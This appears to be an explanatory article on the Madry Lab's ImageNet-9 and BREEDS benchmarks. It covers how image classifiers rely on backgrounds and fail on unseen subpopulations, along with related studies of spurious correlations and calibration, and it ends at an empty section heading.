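# Madry Lab studies of image backgrounds and subpopulation shift: ImageNet-9 and BREEDS

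## Why a classifier can score well and still fail on new images

ImageNet-9 and BREEDS are standard tests for image classifiers, which are programs that assign a label such as "dog" or "canoe" to a photograph. Aleksander Madry's research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) released both in the summer of 2020. *Noise or Signal* (Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues, 2020) introduced ImageNet-9 to measure how much a classifier relies on the scenery around an object. *BREEDS* (Santurkar, Tsipras and Madry, 2020) measured how well a classifier that has learned "dog" from some breeds recognizes dogs of breeds missing from its training photographs. Relying on scenery and failing to recognize new breeds both result from the way classifiers learn.

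### How training and scoring work

A modern image classifier is a neural network, a long calculation with millions of adjustable numbers called parameters. It takes in the pixels of a photograph and returns a score for each possible label, and the label with the highest score is the prediction. To train it, researchers run labelled photographs through the network and compute a loss, a number that grows as the scores drift from the right answers. An algorithm then shifts the parameters slightly in whichever direction lowers the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times. For $n$ photographs $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, and parameters $\theta$, training looks for

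$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on one photograph. The usual name for this is empirical risk minimisation. The formula has no term for which pixels belong to the object.

Accuracy is the share of photographs that the network labels correctly, measured on photographs that researchers held back from training. Researchers usually split one collection at random, so both parts contain the same kinds of objects, in similar proportions and against similar backgrounds. Testing this way can reveal that a network has merely memorised its training photographs, but not that it relies on a rule that works only within that collection.

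ImageNet is the most important collection here. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how ImageNet's builders took their classes from WordNet, a database that groups English words into sets of synonyms and arranges the sets in a hierarchy, with "poodle" below "dog" and "dog" below "animal". They found photographs through Flickr and search engines and used crowd workers to check them. The 1,000-class version has about 1.3 million training photographs and 50,000 for validation. Researchers generally report accuracy on the validation photographs because the organisers kept the labels of the official test set private.

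Each ImageNet photograph has one label, even if it shows several objects. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024), in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*, estimate that 15% to 21% of the validation photographs show objects from more than one class. They also note that dog breeds make up over a tenth of the dataset.

### Grass as evidence of a cow

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019), an earlier paper from Madry's group, gives a simple model of which features a classifier learns to use. In a task with two classes, the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$. A feature is any function $f$ that turns an image $x$ into a number, and its usefulness is the average of $y \cdot f(x)$ over the data. In this model, training lowers the loss by relying on whatever features are useful, with no preference for a tail or a pair of ears over other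 equally useful features.

Suppose the two classes are cows ($+1$) and seals ($-1$), in equal numbers, and that 95% of the cows stand on grass while 95% of the seals lie on a beach. (These figures are invented.) Let one feature be $+1$ for grass and $-1$ for anything else. It agrees with the label 95% of the time, so its usefulness is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. A second feature responds to the animal's outline and is right only 90% of the time, because some animals are far away or half hidden, so its usefulness is 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80. A learner that could keep only one feature would keep the grass feature, but a neural network can combine them and will use both.

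A rule that identifies cows by the grass around them is right on 95% of held-back photographs from the same collection. But it gets every photograph of a cow on a beach wrong, and the original score could not have revealed this.

Something similar happens with real systems. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, submitted three photographs of cows to Clarifai, a commercial labelling service. For cows on an alpine pasture, the top labels included "cow", "pasture" and "grass", each with a confidence of 0.99. For cows on a beach, the top five were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore". For another seaside photograph, the closest label to "cow" was "mammal". Three pictures are only anecdotal evidence, but the paper goes on to measure the effect properly.

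The link between grass and cows is a spurious correlation, a link between a feature and a label that holds in the training data but may not hold elsewhere. The word "spurious" can mislead, because cows do graze on grass and people also use scenery to recognise objects. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) note in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* that people recognise objects faster in their expected surroundings, but are hindered much less than networks when those surroundings are missing. Whether relying on a feature is a mistake depends on where the user intends to use the classifier.

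Geirhos and colleagues also give a toy example, in which they trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were always at the top left or bottom right. Three rules would solve the task: use the shape, the number of white pixels (moons are smaller), or the position. All three do equally well on test images with the same layout, so the score doesn't show which one the network learned. It had learned to use position, and when the researchers broke the link between position and class, its accuracy fell to that of random guessing.

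Some predictive features are invisible to people. Ilyas and colleagues altered photographs by amounts too small for a person to notice, so that an existing classifier would label a dog "cat", for example. They relabelled each photograph to match the classifier's error and trained a new network on the result. The new training set looked mislabelled to people, but the network still reached good accuracy on unaltered photographs, so the faint patterns must have carried real information about the classes. How much this explains is open to dispute. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) accepts that networks can learn such features but argues that some of these small alterations exploit weaknesses in one particular network and use no feature of the data. Even if that is right, training still picks up predictive patterns that no person would think to use.

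### Kinds of distribution shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model is trained on and the data it is later applied to. BREEDS groups shifts into three types by their cause. The first is corruption of the input, such as blur, noise or deliberate tampering. The second is a change of data source, where the classes stay the same but different people took the photographs, with different equipment or in a different place. The third is a change in subpopulations, the kinds of thing that make up a class.

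These sources of failure can overlap. ImageNet's builders collected its validation photographs up to three years after the training ones, using nearly the same procedure, but the later collection unintentionally changed the subpopulations in the "canoe" class. Kisel and colleagues found that the class consists mainly of canoes in the training set, with many kayaks and other boats mixed in, while the validation set has only kayaks.

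A subpopulation can shift in two quite different ways. If poodles are 5% of the training dogs and half of the test dogs, the network has at least had some poodles to learn from. If there were no poodles in training, it has to work out that they are dogs from what it knows of other breeds. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, make this distinction exact. They split an image $x$ into core features $x_{core}$, which mark the class wherever it appears, and attributes $a$, such as the background, which may vary. The probability of a label given the image then becomes a product:

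$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{P(x_{core} \mid y)}{P(x_{core})} \cdot \frac{P(a \mid y, x_{core})}{P(a \mid x_{core})} \cdot P(y)$$

They assume that the first factor stays fixed between training and test, so all the problems come from the other two. A spurious correlation inflates the middle factor. For example, grass is so common in training images of cows that its presence raises the probability of "cow". Under attribute imbalance, some attributes are much rarer than others in training, and the classifier is less confident about them. Class imbalance shifts $P(y)$ towards the common classes.

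The fourth type, attribute generalisation, covers the poodles missing from the training set. The attribute has zero probability in training but not in testing. This is different in kind from an attribute being rare, because there are no examples to give extra weight to. Yang and colleagues cite BREEDS as the motivating case. I think the fit is a little loose, as it would be in any such scheme, because a poodle's coat is part of what makes it a dog, whereas a background can be separated from a cow.

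BREEDS uses "subpopulation shift" to mean testing on groups that don't appear in training. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of ten datasets with shifts from real applications, calls this "domain generalization". It uses "subpopulation shift" only for changes in the proportions of groups that all appear in training.

### What earlier tests had found

By 2020 several groups had measured the effect of surroundings, each with a different blind spot.

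Zhu, Xie and Yuille (2016), in *Object Recognition with and without Objects*, blacked out the rectangle around the labelled object in ImageNet photographs and trained AlexNet, an influential early network, on what remained. It chose the right class out of 1,000 for 14.4% of the test images, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. The researchers then merged the classes into 127 broader ones so that people could take the test too. On backgrounds alone, the network scored 41.65% and the volunteers 18.36%. On images cropped to the object, the volunteers did better, scoring 81.25% to the network's 75.32%.

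So the backgrounds hold a good deal of information, more than people can extract, though some of it may lie in the black rectangle, which still shows the object's height and width. But a network trained only on these images can only use the information they contain. When Zhu and colleagues gave the same images to an AlexNet trained on whole photographs, it scored 3.83%, far above chance but far below the 14.4% scored by the network trained on backgrounds. This result doesn't show how much an ordinary classifier depends on background when the object is visible.

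Beery and colleagues studied the problem using 57,868 images from 20 camera traps in the American Southwest. Camera traps are fixed cameras that take a picture when an animal passes, so the view barely changes between pictures. They trained a classifier on images from ten of the locations, then tested it at those locations and at nine new ones. Error rose from 19.06% at the familiar locations to 41.04% at the new ones, although the mix of species was similar overall. Cropping each image to a box around the animal lowered the error rates to 8.14% and 19.56%, but error still more than doubled at the new locations, so scenery is unlikely to be the only cause. Lighting and camera type also differed between locations. The dataset is still in use, and *WildIng* (2026) combines it with photographs from the African savanna to study recognition across regions.

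In 2019, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues created *ObjectNet*, a test set of 50,000 images with no training set, to try to break the usual correlations when the pictures were taken. They had crowd workers photograph household objects at home, following instructions that randomised the background, object rotation and viewpoint. On the 113 classes shared with ImageNet, the performance of leading classifiers dropped by 40–45%.

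Because three things change at once, it is hard to say how much of that drop the background caused. Borji (2020), in *ObjectNet Dataset*, objected that the test had given whole cluttered scenes to classifiers meant for single objects, and found that classifying each object in isolation removed a large part of the drop. *The Foes of Neural Network's Data Efficiency Among Unnecessary Input Dimensions* (2021) takes the same result as evidence of background bias. But cropping to the object removes the clutter and the background together, so the result doesn't show which of them lowered accuracy.

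*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) uses a dataset called Waterbirds that varies the background directly. The researchers cut birds out of their photographs and pasted them onto water scenes (ocean or lake) or land scenes (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In training, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land. Of 4,795 training images, only 56 show a waterbird on land. After ordinary training, a ResNet-50, a standard network, reached 97.3% accuracy on average but 60.0% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background.

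The average is less impressive than it looks because the authors weight it by the training proportions, so a rule that used only the background would score 95%. That rule would score zero on the rare combinations, where the network did better, so the network had evidently learned something about birds as well. Waterbirds has become a standard test, but *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports that three of the species labelled as waterbirds are landbirds. The creators of Waterbirds also chose the 95% themselves, so the dataset shows what a network does with a strong correlation but provides little evidence of how strong the correlations in ImageNet are.

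### Two papers from one group

Kai Xiao, Logan Engstrom, Andrew Ilyas and Madry posted *Noise or Signal* on 17 June 2020. Shibani Santurkar, Dimitris Tsipras and Madry posted BREEDS on 11 August. Both papers appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in 2021. All of these authors except Xiao had worked on the 2019 paper about features that people cannot see.

For ImageNet-9, Xiao and colleagues take ImageNet photographs in nine broad classes, separate the object from the background, and remove or swap one of them, so that the same object can appear against different backgrounds. This isolates the background in a way that new camera locations and ObjectNet could not, but the edited images are artificial. For BREEDS, Santurkar and colleagues leave the photographs unchanged and regroup the labels. They merge ImageNet classes into broader categories with the help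 of the WordNet hierarchy, then train on some of the original classes in each category and test on the rest. Because two breeds of dog differ in many ways at once, it is not possible to tell from a drop in accuracy which differences mattered.

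## How ImageNet-9 measures reliance on backgrounds

Xiao and colleagues built ImageNet-9 from ImageNet photographs that come with a bounding box, a rectangle marking where the labelled object is.

### Taking the photographs apart

Too few photographs have bounding boxes to fill 1,000 separate classes, so the researchers used shared ancestors in WordNet to merge 370 ImageNet classes into nine broad ones: dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish. "Dog" includes 116 of the original classes and "fish" includes 16. They then removed surplus images at random, leaving 5,045 training images and 450 test images in each broad class.

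A box around a dog also contains some lawn, so the researchers used GrabCut to find the dog's outline. This algorithm starts from the box and sorts the pixels into object and surroundings, largely by colour. They used only photographs with exactly one box, and dropped those where GrabCut failed or where the usual cropping would remove half the box or more. For the test set, they also checked the cut-outs by hand and discarded those that had kept a lot of the old background or missed the object. They did not check the training cut-outs this way, so those are rougher.

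To remove an object, the researchers blacked out its bounding box in some versions of the dataset. In others, they took the largest strip of the photograph outside the box, tiled it across the whole frame, and used the result to fill the box. They avoided neural networks that paint in missing regions because such a network might have learned that an insect is the most likely thing to put on a flower. They also excluded boxes that covered more than 90% of the image, and removed test images by hand if another object of the same class, such as a second dog, was still visible outside the box.

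The result is one set of originals and seven altered versions.

| Version | Object | Background | How the pipeline finds the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Unchanged | Unchanged | Not needed |
| Only-BG-B | Black rectangle | Unchanged | Bounding box |
| Only-BG-T | Rectangle of tiled background | Unchanged | Bounding box |
| No-FG | Black silhouette | Unchanged | GrabCut |
| Only-FG | Unchanged | Black | GrabCut |
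| Mixed-Same | Unchanged | From a random image of the same class | GrabCut |
| Mixed-Rand | Unchanged | From a random image of a random class | GrabCut |
| Mixed-Next | Unchanged | From a random image of the next class in a fixed order | GrabCut |

The mixed versions take their new backgrounds from Only-BG-T. A larger training set, IN-9L, contains the ImageNet photographs from the same 370 classes, whether or not they have bounding boxes, and is about four times the size of the basic training set.

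### The background gap

Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand contain the same kind of cut-and-paste image. In the first, the scenery points to the right class, and in the second it says nothing about the class. The background gap is the difference in accuracy between them:

$$\text{background gap} = \text{accuracy on Mixed-Same} - \text{accuracy on Mixed-Rand}$$

A ResNet-50 trained on all of ImageNet scored 82.3% on Mixed-Same and 76.3% on Mixed-Rand, a gap of 6.0 percentage points, or about 240 fewer correct answers on the 4,050 test images. A ResNet-50 trained on IN-9L scored 89.9% and 75.6%, a gap of 14.3 points. Across all the architectures tested, the gap ranged from 6 to 14 points after training on ImageNet and from 13 to 22 after training on IN-9L.

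Xiao and colleagues tried to find out why training on full ImageNet gives the smaller gap. Perhaps distinguishing 1,000 classes forces a network to rely on the object, since two breeds of dog often appear against similar backgrounds. They trained networks on the same photographs divided into 9 to 144 classes, and using 144 classes narrowed the gap by only 2.3 points, to 13.3. Varying the amount of data for these classes made no noticeable difference, and they left the question open.

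Comparing Mixed-Rand with Mixed-Same, rather than with the original photographs, should largely cancel the effects of flaws in the cut-outs. In both versions, the cut-outs have rough edges and can carry traces of their old surroundings. The ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 scored 96.2% on the original photographs and 19.9 points lower on Mixed-Rand. But it also lost 13.9 points on Mixed-Same, where the background still comes from the right class. The gap between the two mixed versions is therefore 6.0 points.

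Some of those 13.9 points may still be a real effect of scenery. "Bird" covers both hens and albatrosses, so Mixed-Same can place a hen against an ocean background. Any harm from such mismatches lowers the Mixed-Same score and shrinks the gap, which measures only the information that backgrounds carry about the nine broad classes. The gap also shrinks because about one in nine Mixed-Rand backgrounds should come from the right class by chance. Mixed-Next rules out these matches, and on it the IN-9L network scored 71.2%, 18.7 points below its Mixed-Same score.

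Object size is harder to remove, because the filled box shows roughly how large the missing object was, and size is a clue to class. To measure this effect, the researchers took a network trained on Only-FG, which has no scenery, and tested it on the background-only images. It scored about 23%, compared with 11% for guessing. They cite this result as another reason to compare mixed versions with each other. That comparison may not cancel the effect completely, though, because every pasted background still has a tiled patch where its own object used to be, and in Mixed-Same that object belonged to the right class.

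Researchers still use these pairs of images, with refinements. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) matches individual Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand images that show the same object at the same position and scale. It then repeats the comparison with Only-FG, in case a result depends on the particular background pasted in.

*DECAF* (You, 2026) used ImageNet-9 to audit 72 models and found that equally large differences between a model's scores for two versions of an image can reflect different behaviour. The method reveals both versions bit by bit and tracks the difference in scores. A difference partway through may have the same direction as the final one, have the opposite direction, or disappear by the end. Among cases with nearly identical overall differences, this breakdown matched separately measured behaviour 96.4% of the time, compared with 35.0% for size alone.

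### What scenery is worth on its own

Xiao and colleagues also trained networks on backgrounds alone. These networks scored between 42% and 49% on the original photographs, about four times the 11% expected from guessing. The network trained on No-FG scored 70.9% on No-FG test images, but those images keep the object's silhouette, so the score doesn't measure the use of background alone.

Like Zhu and colleagues' earlier experiment on blacked-out objects, this result shows that backgrounds contain information about the class, but not that an ordinary classifier uses it. The evidence that classifiers do use it comes from networks trained on whole photographs and tested on Only-BG-T. The ResNet-50 trained on IN-9L scored 43.6%, nearly as high as the networks trained only on backgrounds, while the one trained on full ImageNet scored 17.8%.

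For each test image, the researchers then recorded whether a network correctly classified the original, the Mixed-Rand version (standing in for the object alone) and the Only-BG-T version (standing in for the background alone). If it was right on the original and wrong on Mixed-Rand, they counted the image as needing its background. The network classified some of these images correctly from the background alone, and others only when object and background appeared together. Images that needed their background made up about 35% of the test set for a network trained on the basic nine-class set. In only 3% of images, the original background misled the network when it could otherwise classify the object.

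The 35% figure is probably too high. It comes from comparing results on the originals and Mixed-Rand, so an image that the network gets wrong because of a ragged cut-out counts as one that needs its background. This network's accuracy was 86.0% on the originals, 73.8% on Mixed-Same and 53.6% on Mixed-Rand, so more than a third of the drop occurred with backgrounds that still matched the class. The network also had a smaller training set than the IN-9L network, which lost 20.7 points between the originals and Mixed-Rand, compared with 32.4 here.

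### Searching for the worst background

For 87.5% of objects, Xiao and colleagues found at least one background that made a ResNet-50 predict the background's class instead of the object's. They tested this by pasting each object onto backgrounds extracted from other images. This is the most quoted number from the paper, and the published abstract rounds it to 88%.

Let $w(f,b)$ be 1 if pasting object $f$ onto background $b$ makes the network answer with the class of $b$, and 0 otherwise. With $n$ objects and $m$ backgrounds from other classes, the average rate of failure and the worst-case rate are

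$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{f}\frac{1}{m}\sum_{b} w(f,b) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{1}{n}\sum_{f}\max_{b}\, w(f,b)$$

The worst-case rate can be high even when each background rarely fools the network. Suppose each background had a 1% chance of fooling the network on a given object, independently of the others. With 200 backgrounds, the chance that at least one succeeds is $1 - 0.99^{200}$, or about 87%. (These figures are invented, and real backgrounds are not independent.) Because adding backgrounds can only raise the worst-case rate, the rate means little without the size of the pool. It measures how often an opponent who chooses the background could fool the network, which is very weak evidence of how often the network will fail on ordinary photographs.

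The most effective insect background made the network classify 52% of the non-insect objects as insects, while most insect backgrounds did so far less often. For 66.55% of the non-insect objects, at least one insect background caused this error. Chance alone would not produce these failures, and they suggest that the network treats a few scenes as very strong evidence of an insect.

The researchers released the test sets as a public Backgrounds Challenge, which other groups use to compare training methods. *Noise or Signal* reports that training on Mixed-Rand reduces reliance on backgrounds. *Robustness through Data Augmentation Loss Consistency* (2021) also trained on Mixed-Rand images and reported accuracy on all seven altered versions. It treated high accuracy as good when the object is visible and low accuracy as good when only the background is shown.

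That second target is debatable. If a picture shows only water, "fish" is a sensible guess, and a classifier that has to give an answer does nothing wrong by choosing it. Xiao and colleagues make nearly the same point about a partly hidden object under water. They object that networks often can't recognise a dog under water, while people still can. But they ran no human study on the ImageNet-9 images. Xiao and colleagues infer that networks rely on backgrounds more than people do because most ImageNet objects are easy for a person to recognise. This is plausible for clean photographs, but it doesn't show how well people would recognise objects in rough composites.

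### Whether pasting does the damage

Subtracting accuracy on Mixed-Rand from accuracy on Mixed-Same measures reliance on backgrounds if pasting lowers both accuracies equally. Li (2026), in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, checks the effect of pasting directly by cutting out an object, pasting it back over its own surroundings, and seeing whether the classifier's answers change. Li excludes a classifier if its number of correct answers on 800 such images changes by more than eight.

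The study used eight kinds of object and eight kinds of background from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with object outlines. A pairing gives each kind of object a different kind of background, so there are 40,320 possible pairings. Li split 40 ImageNet classifiers into two halves of similar strength, used one half to find the pairing with the lowest accuracy, and tested that pairing on the other half. The second test was needed because a pairing found by any worst-case search might be hard only for the classifiers and photographs used to find it.

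On new photographs, 14 of the 20 held-out classifiers passed the pasting check. Their mean accuracy fell from 50.3% over random pairings to 43.7% on the hardest pairing. Including all 20 barely changed the drop, so damage from pasting is unlikely to explain it. The six failures are still a concern for ImageNet-9, which relies on automatic outlines and has no such check for each classifier. Li's check also measures only the net change, so a newly misclassified image can cancel out a newly correct one.

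The 6.6-point drop differs from a background gap because its baseline is random scenery instead of matching scenery. Accuracy fell unevenly, by 22.9 points for airplanes on buildings and 13.9 points for trucks on the sea. Without those two objects and two backgrounds, the drop was about 3 points, too uncertain to meet the standard Li had set in advance. The rarity of these pairings can't fully explain the drops, because 37% of COCO images with airplanes also show a building, while only 2% of those with trucks show the sea.

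Another way to avoid pasting is to leave everything in place and damage one region at a time. Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, had paid workers outline the objects in about 26,000 ImageNet photographs, grouped into ten classes. They added random noise to the object or to the background and measured accuracy in each case, $a_{fg}$ and $a_{bg}$. With $\bar a$ as the mean of the two, their measure is

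$$\text{relative foreground sensitivity} = \frac{a_{bg} - a_{fg}}{2\min(\bar a,\, 1-\bar a)}$$

The denominator is the largest difference possible for that mean, so the measure runs from −1 to 1. For example, a network that scores 80% with a noisy background and 60% with a noisy object has a mean of 70%. The difference could be at most 60 points for that mean, so the network's sensitivity is 20/60, or 0.33. Positive values mean the object matters more than the background.

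On average, the networks were more sensitive to noise on the object than on the background. This varied by class, and for ships, noise on the background often did more harm. ResNets trained to resist small adversarial changes to images were relatively more sensitive to the background than ordinary ones, which surprised the researchers. Noise tests something different from Mixed-Rand because it makes the background harder to recognize, whereas Mixed-Rand swaps in a background that gives clear evidence for the wrong answer.

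### Unedited photographs and degrees of mismatch

*A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) uses a test set of unedited photographs called CounterAnimal. It contains about 13,000 photographs of 45 kinds of animal from iNaturalist, a site where people share wildlife sightings. The researchers labelled the backgrounds by hand and chose an easy and a hard background for each animal. They tested CLIP models, which learn from web images paired with text. One such model recognised 97.62% of polar bears on snow and 70.91% on grass.

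The researchers had also used that model to help choose the backgrounds. They kept only animals for which its accuracy varied by more than five points between backgrounds, so its accuracy was guaranteed to drop. Better evidence comes from CLIP models with a different design and training data, whose accuracy still fell by 9 to 21 points. Classifiers trained on ImageNet were less affected. This doesn't prove that they rely less on backgrounds, since the researchers didn't select the photographs to expose weaknesses in these classifiers.

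Real photographs also differ in more than their backgrounds, which is the problem ImageNet-9 was built to solve. A bear on grass may differ from a bear on snow in its pose, its distance from the camera or the light. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) argues that reliance on backgrounds cannot by itself explain the gaps in CounterAnimal for the models it examined.

All these tests sort backgrounds into a few types. In Mixed-Rand, for instance, a reptile's background and a musical instrument's background are equally wrong for an insect. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, instead used a scale of how far an object is from a scene's original class. They removed the objects from 1,137 ImageNet scenes, filled the holes with an inpainting network under human supervision, and inserted objects from up to 918 classes. They measured the distance between the object's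 class and the scene's original class by comparing the numbers that represent the two classes in the final layers of ten trained classifiers, then averaging the results.

Accuracy fell steadily as the distance grew for all 35 models tested, dropping by 9 to 19 points between the closest pairings and the most distant. The drop persisted after the researchers controlled for the object's size and position and, in a separate sample, for visible edges around the cut-out. In a minority of scenes, more often those with human surroundings, accuracy rose with distance.

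The result is partly circular because the scale comes from classifiers. Other networks trained without ImageNet labels gave a similar decline once the researchers fitted a labelling layer to them, but distances from WordNet gave a different curve. So the decline depends on how classifiers measure similarity, which may differ from how a person would judge it or a dictionary would define it.

Bersch and colleagues also examined a vision transformer, a model that processes an image as a grid of patches. In some of its errors, many patches still indicated the right object, but that information was lost when the model combined the patches into one answer. A simple rule that sometimes replaced the top answer with the second-ranked one raised accuracy by 5.7 points on the images used to tune the rule.

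## How BREEDS tests recognition of unseen kinds

To build BREEDS, Santurkar and colleagues needed broad classes whose members look alike, and WordNet does not reliably supply them.

### Repairing the hierarchy

WordNet organizes words by meaning, so it often groups objects by function. Umbrellas and roofs both fall under "covering", although they look nothing alike. A category's depth in the hierarchy is a poor guide to how specific it is, since the branch under "dog" is 25 times larger than the one under "cat". A category can also have several parents, so broad classes may overlap. Other researchers had earlier clustered WordNet automatically into 36 classes, and two of these, "covering" and "commodity", shared 49 ImageNet classes.

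Santurkar and colleagues edited the hierarchy by hand using four operations. They collapsed categories to remove needless levels, linking each collapsed category's parents directly to its children. They deleted abstract categories such as "covering", along with all their links, and added links to give the children of deleted categories new parents. They inserted dummy categories above existing ones to push the existing ones down a level, so that categories of similar breadth ended up at the same depth. After these edits, "dog" is at the same depth as "cat" and "flower", and every category has a single parent. The researchers also dropped some ImageNet classes that did not fit anywhere.

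Some odd groupings remain. In one of the published tasks, "footwear" includes knee pads and Christmas stockings, and networks have to recognise corn and acorns as "fruit" after training on strawberries, pineapples, jackfruit and apples. Some of the errors on these classes are probably due more to the grouping than to the network.

### From hierarchy to task

To make a task, the researchers choose a depth, and each category at that depth becomes a superclass. The ImageNet classes beneath it are its subclasses. The researchers discard superclasses with too few subclasses and randomly draw the same number of subclasses from each of the others to keep the superclasses balanced. They then randomly split each superclass's subclasses in half. One half goes into the source domain, which is used for training, and the other goes into the target domain.

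| Task | Part of the hierarchy | Depth | Superclasses | Subclasses per superclass | Examples of superclasses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-13 | Everything | 3 | 13 | 20 (10 source, 10 target) | Mammal, furniture |
| Entity-30 | Everything | 4 | 30 | 8 (4 source, 4 target) | Fruit, carnivore |
| Living-17 | Living things | 5 | 17 | 4 (2 source, 2 target) | Bear, ape |
| Non-living-26 | Non-living things | 5 | 26 | 4 (2 source, 2 target) | Fence, ball |

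In Living-17, the superclass "bear" has four subclasses. The random split put American black bears and sloth bears in the source domain, and brown bears and polar bears in the target domain. The network trains on photographs of the two source species, labelled only "bear". Source accuracy is measured on held-back photographs of those species, and target accuracy on photographs of brown bears and polar bears, for which the right answer is still "bear".

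Other researchers can build their own versions with the group's code library. Its guide, *Creating BREEDS subpopulation shift benchmarks*, explains how to set the depth in the class hierarchy, restrict a task to one branch, or make the split easier or harder.

### The check with people

A classifier can be expected to recognize new subclasses of a superclass only if they share visible features with the source subclasses it was trained on. To check for such features, Santurkar and colleagues showed crowd workers two unnamed groups of photographs, each with 20 source images from one superclass, and asked them to sort 12 new photographs into the two groups. For example, a worker might see black bears and sloth bears in one group and macaws and lorikeets in the other, then have to place a polar bear. In a control version, the new photographs came from the source subclasses.

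The workers were only slightly less accurate on target images than on source images, and for Entity-30 and Living-17 the difference was within the margin of error. They also did better on these tasks than on similar ones made from the automatic clusters, even without a shift, so the hand editing seems to have helped.

The researchers gave DenseNet-121, their most accurate network, the same choice between two superclasses that they gave the workers, and counted the one it scored higher as its answer. It was more accurate than the workers on source images but less accurate on target images.

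The comparison somewhat favours humans. Adults can recognise bears even when the word "bear" is hidden, and most have seen pictures of polar bears, while the network learned only from the source photographs. The study is good evidence that the superclasses make visual sense, but weaker evidence that anything could match human accuracy after learning only from those photographs.

### How far accuracy falls

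On the full tasks, networks choose among 13 to 30 superclasses instead of two. Santurkar and colleagues trained them from scratch, meaning from random starting parameters, on source photographs only. To compare training methods that also change source accuracy, they use

$$\text{relative accuracy} = \frac{\text{target accuracy}}{\text{source accuracy}}$$

For a ResNet-50 on Living-17 this is 58.2/92.4, or 0.63, so the network kept 63% of its source accuracy.

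| Task | Source accuracy | Target accuracy | Drop in points | Relative accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-13 | 91.5% | 62.5% | 29.1 | 68% |
| Entity-30 | 89.3% | 51.2% | 38.1 | 57% |
| Living-17 | 92.4% | 58.2% | 34.2 | 63% |
| Non-living-26 | 88.1% | 41.8% | 46.3 | 47% |

Relative accuracy needs to be read alongside source accuracy, because a program that guessed at random would do equally badly on both domains and have a relative accuracy of 100%. Comparing the four tasks is also risky, because they differ in the number of possible answers, the number of training photographs and how closely related the subclasses are. Within a task, networks with higher source accuracy generally kept a larger share of it. The drop in accuracy varied widely between superclasses, although their source accuracy was fairly similar.

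Target accuracy depends heavily on how subclasses are split between source and target. Entity-13's "reptile" has snakes, lizards and turtles in both domains, so each target reptile has fairly close relatives in training. A harder split might train on snakes and lizards and keep all the turtles for the test. Santurkar and colleagues compared random splits with easier ones, where source and target subclasses are close together in the hierarchy, and harder ones, where they are far apart. Source accuracy hardly changed, but target accuracy was considerably lower on the harder splits. A BREEDS score therefore measures a network's performance on one particular split. Living-17 has only two source subclasses per superclass, so a different random split could change the result for a class like "bear" a good deal.

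### Newer networks, and how confident they are

In *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (2026), Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu repeated the test with five architectures trained from scratch, including two newer designs. On Living-17, accuracy fell by 32.4 points for ResNet-50, 32.1 for ConvNeXt-T (a more recent convolutional network) and 37.2 for the vision transformer ViT-B/16. On Non-living-26, the drops for all five ranged from 32.9 to 38.6 points, so newer architectures alone have not solved the problem.

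The study was mainly about confidence, the probability that a network assigns to its chosen answer. A well-calibrated network is right on, for example, 80% of the images where its confidence is 80%. On Living-17, the ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 89.2% to 56.8%, but its average confidence fell by only 8.9 points, to 84.4%. Su and colleagues sorted predictions into 15 bands by confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bands, weighting each band by its number of predictions. The result, called the calibration error, rose from 4.5 points on source images to 27.6 on target images.

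To test whether confidence always lags behind falling accuracy, the researchers degraded the source photographs with 15 standard types of corruption, such as noise and blur, each at five strengths. For each type, they estimated the strength that would reduce accuracy as much as the unseen kinds did. They could match 11 of the 15 types on each BREEDS task. At equal losses of accuracy on Living-17, corruption lowered confidence by 19.0 points on average, compared with 8.9 for unseen kinds. On Non-living-26, the figures were 23.1 and 16.2. The researchers ran this comparison only on ResNet-50, but the result held on all four datasets they tried.

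Temperature scaling can partly correct a network's confidence after training. It divides the network's scores by a single number before converting them to probabilities, which usually lowers an overconfident network's confidence. Su and colleagues chose that number using held-back source photographs, as a developer without target images would have to. The calibration error on Living-17's target images fell from 27.6 to 19.6 points, while on source images it fell to 2.2. A more flexible method that adjusts each class separately left an error of 25.3 points on the target images.

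Choosing the number with labelled target images instead reduced the target error to 2 to 5 points across the datasets. But it made the network underconfident on source images, raising the error there to about 10 points. To choose the right number for each photograph, a developer would have to know whether it showed an unseen kind, and the network's confidence is a poor way to tell. A confidence threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of images of familiar kinds detected only 12% to 16% of images of unseen kinds on the BREEDS tasks and a larger ImageNet task.

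### Controlled shifts and real ones

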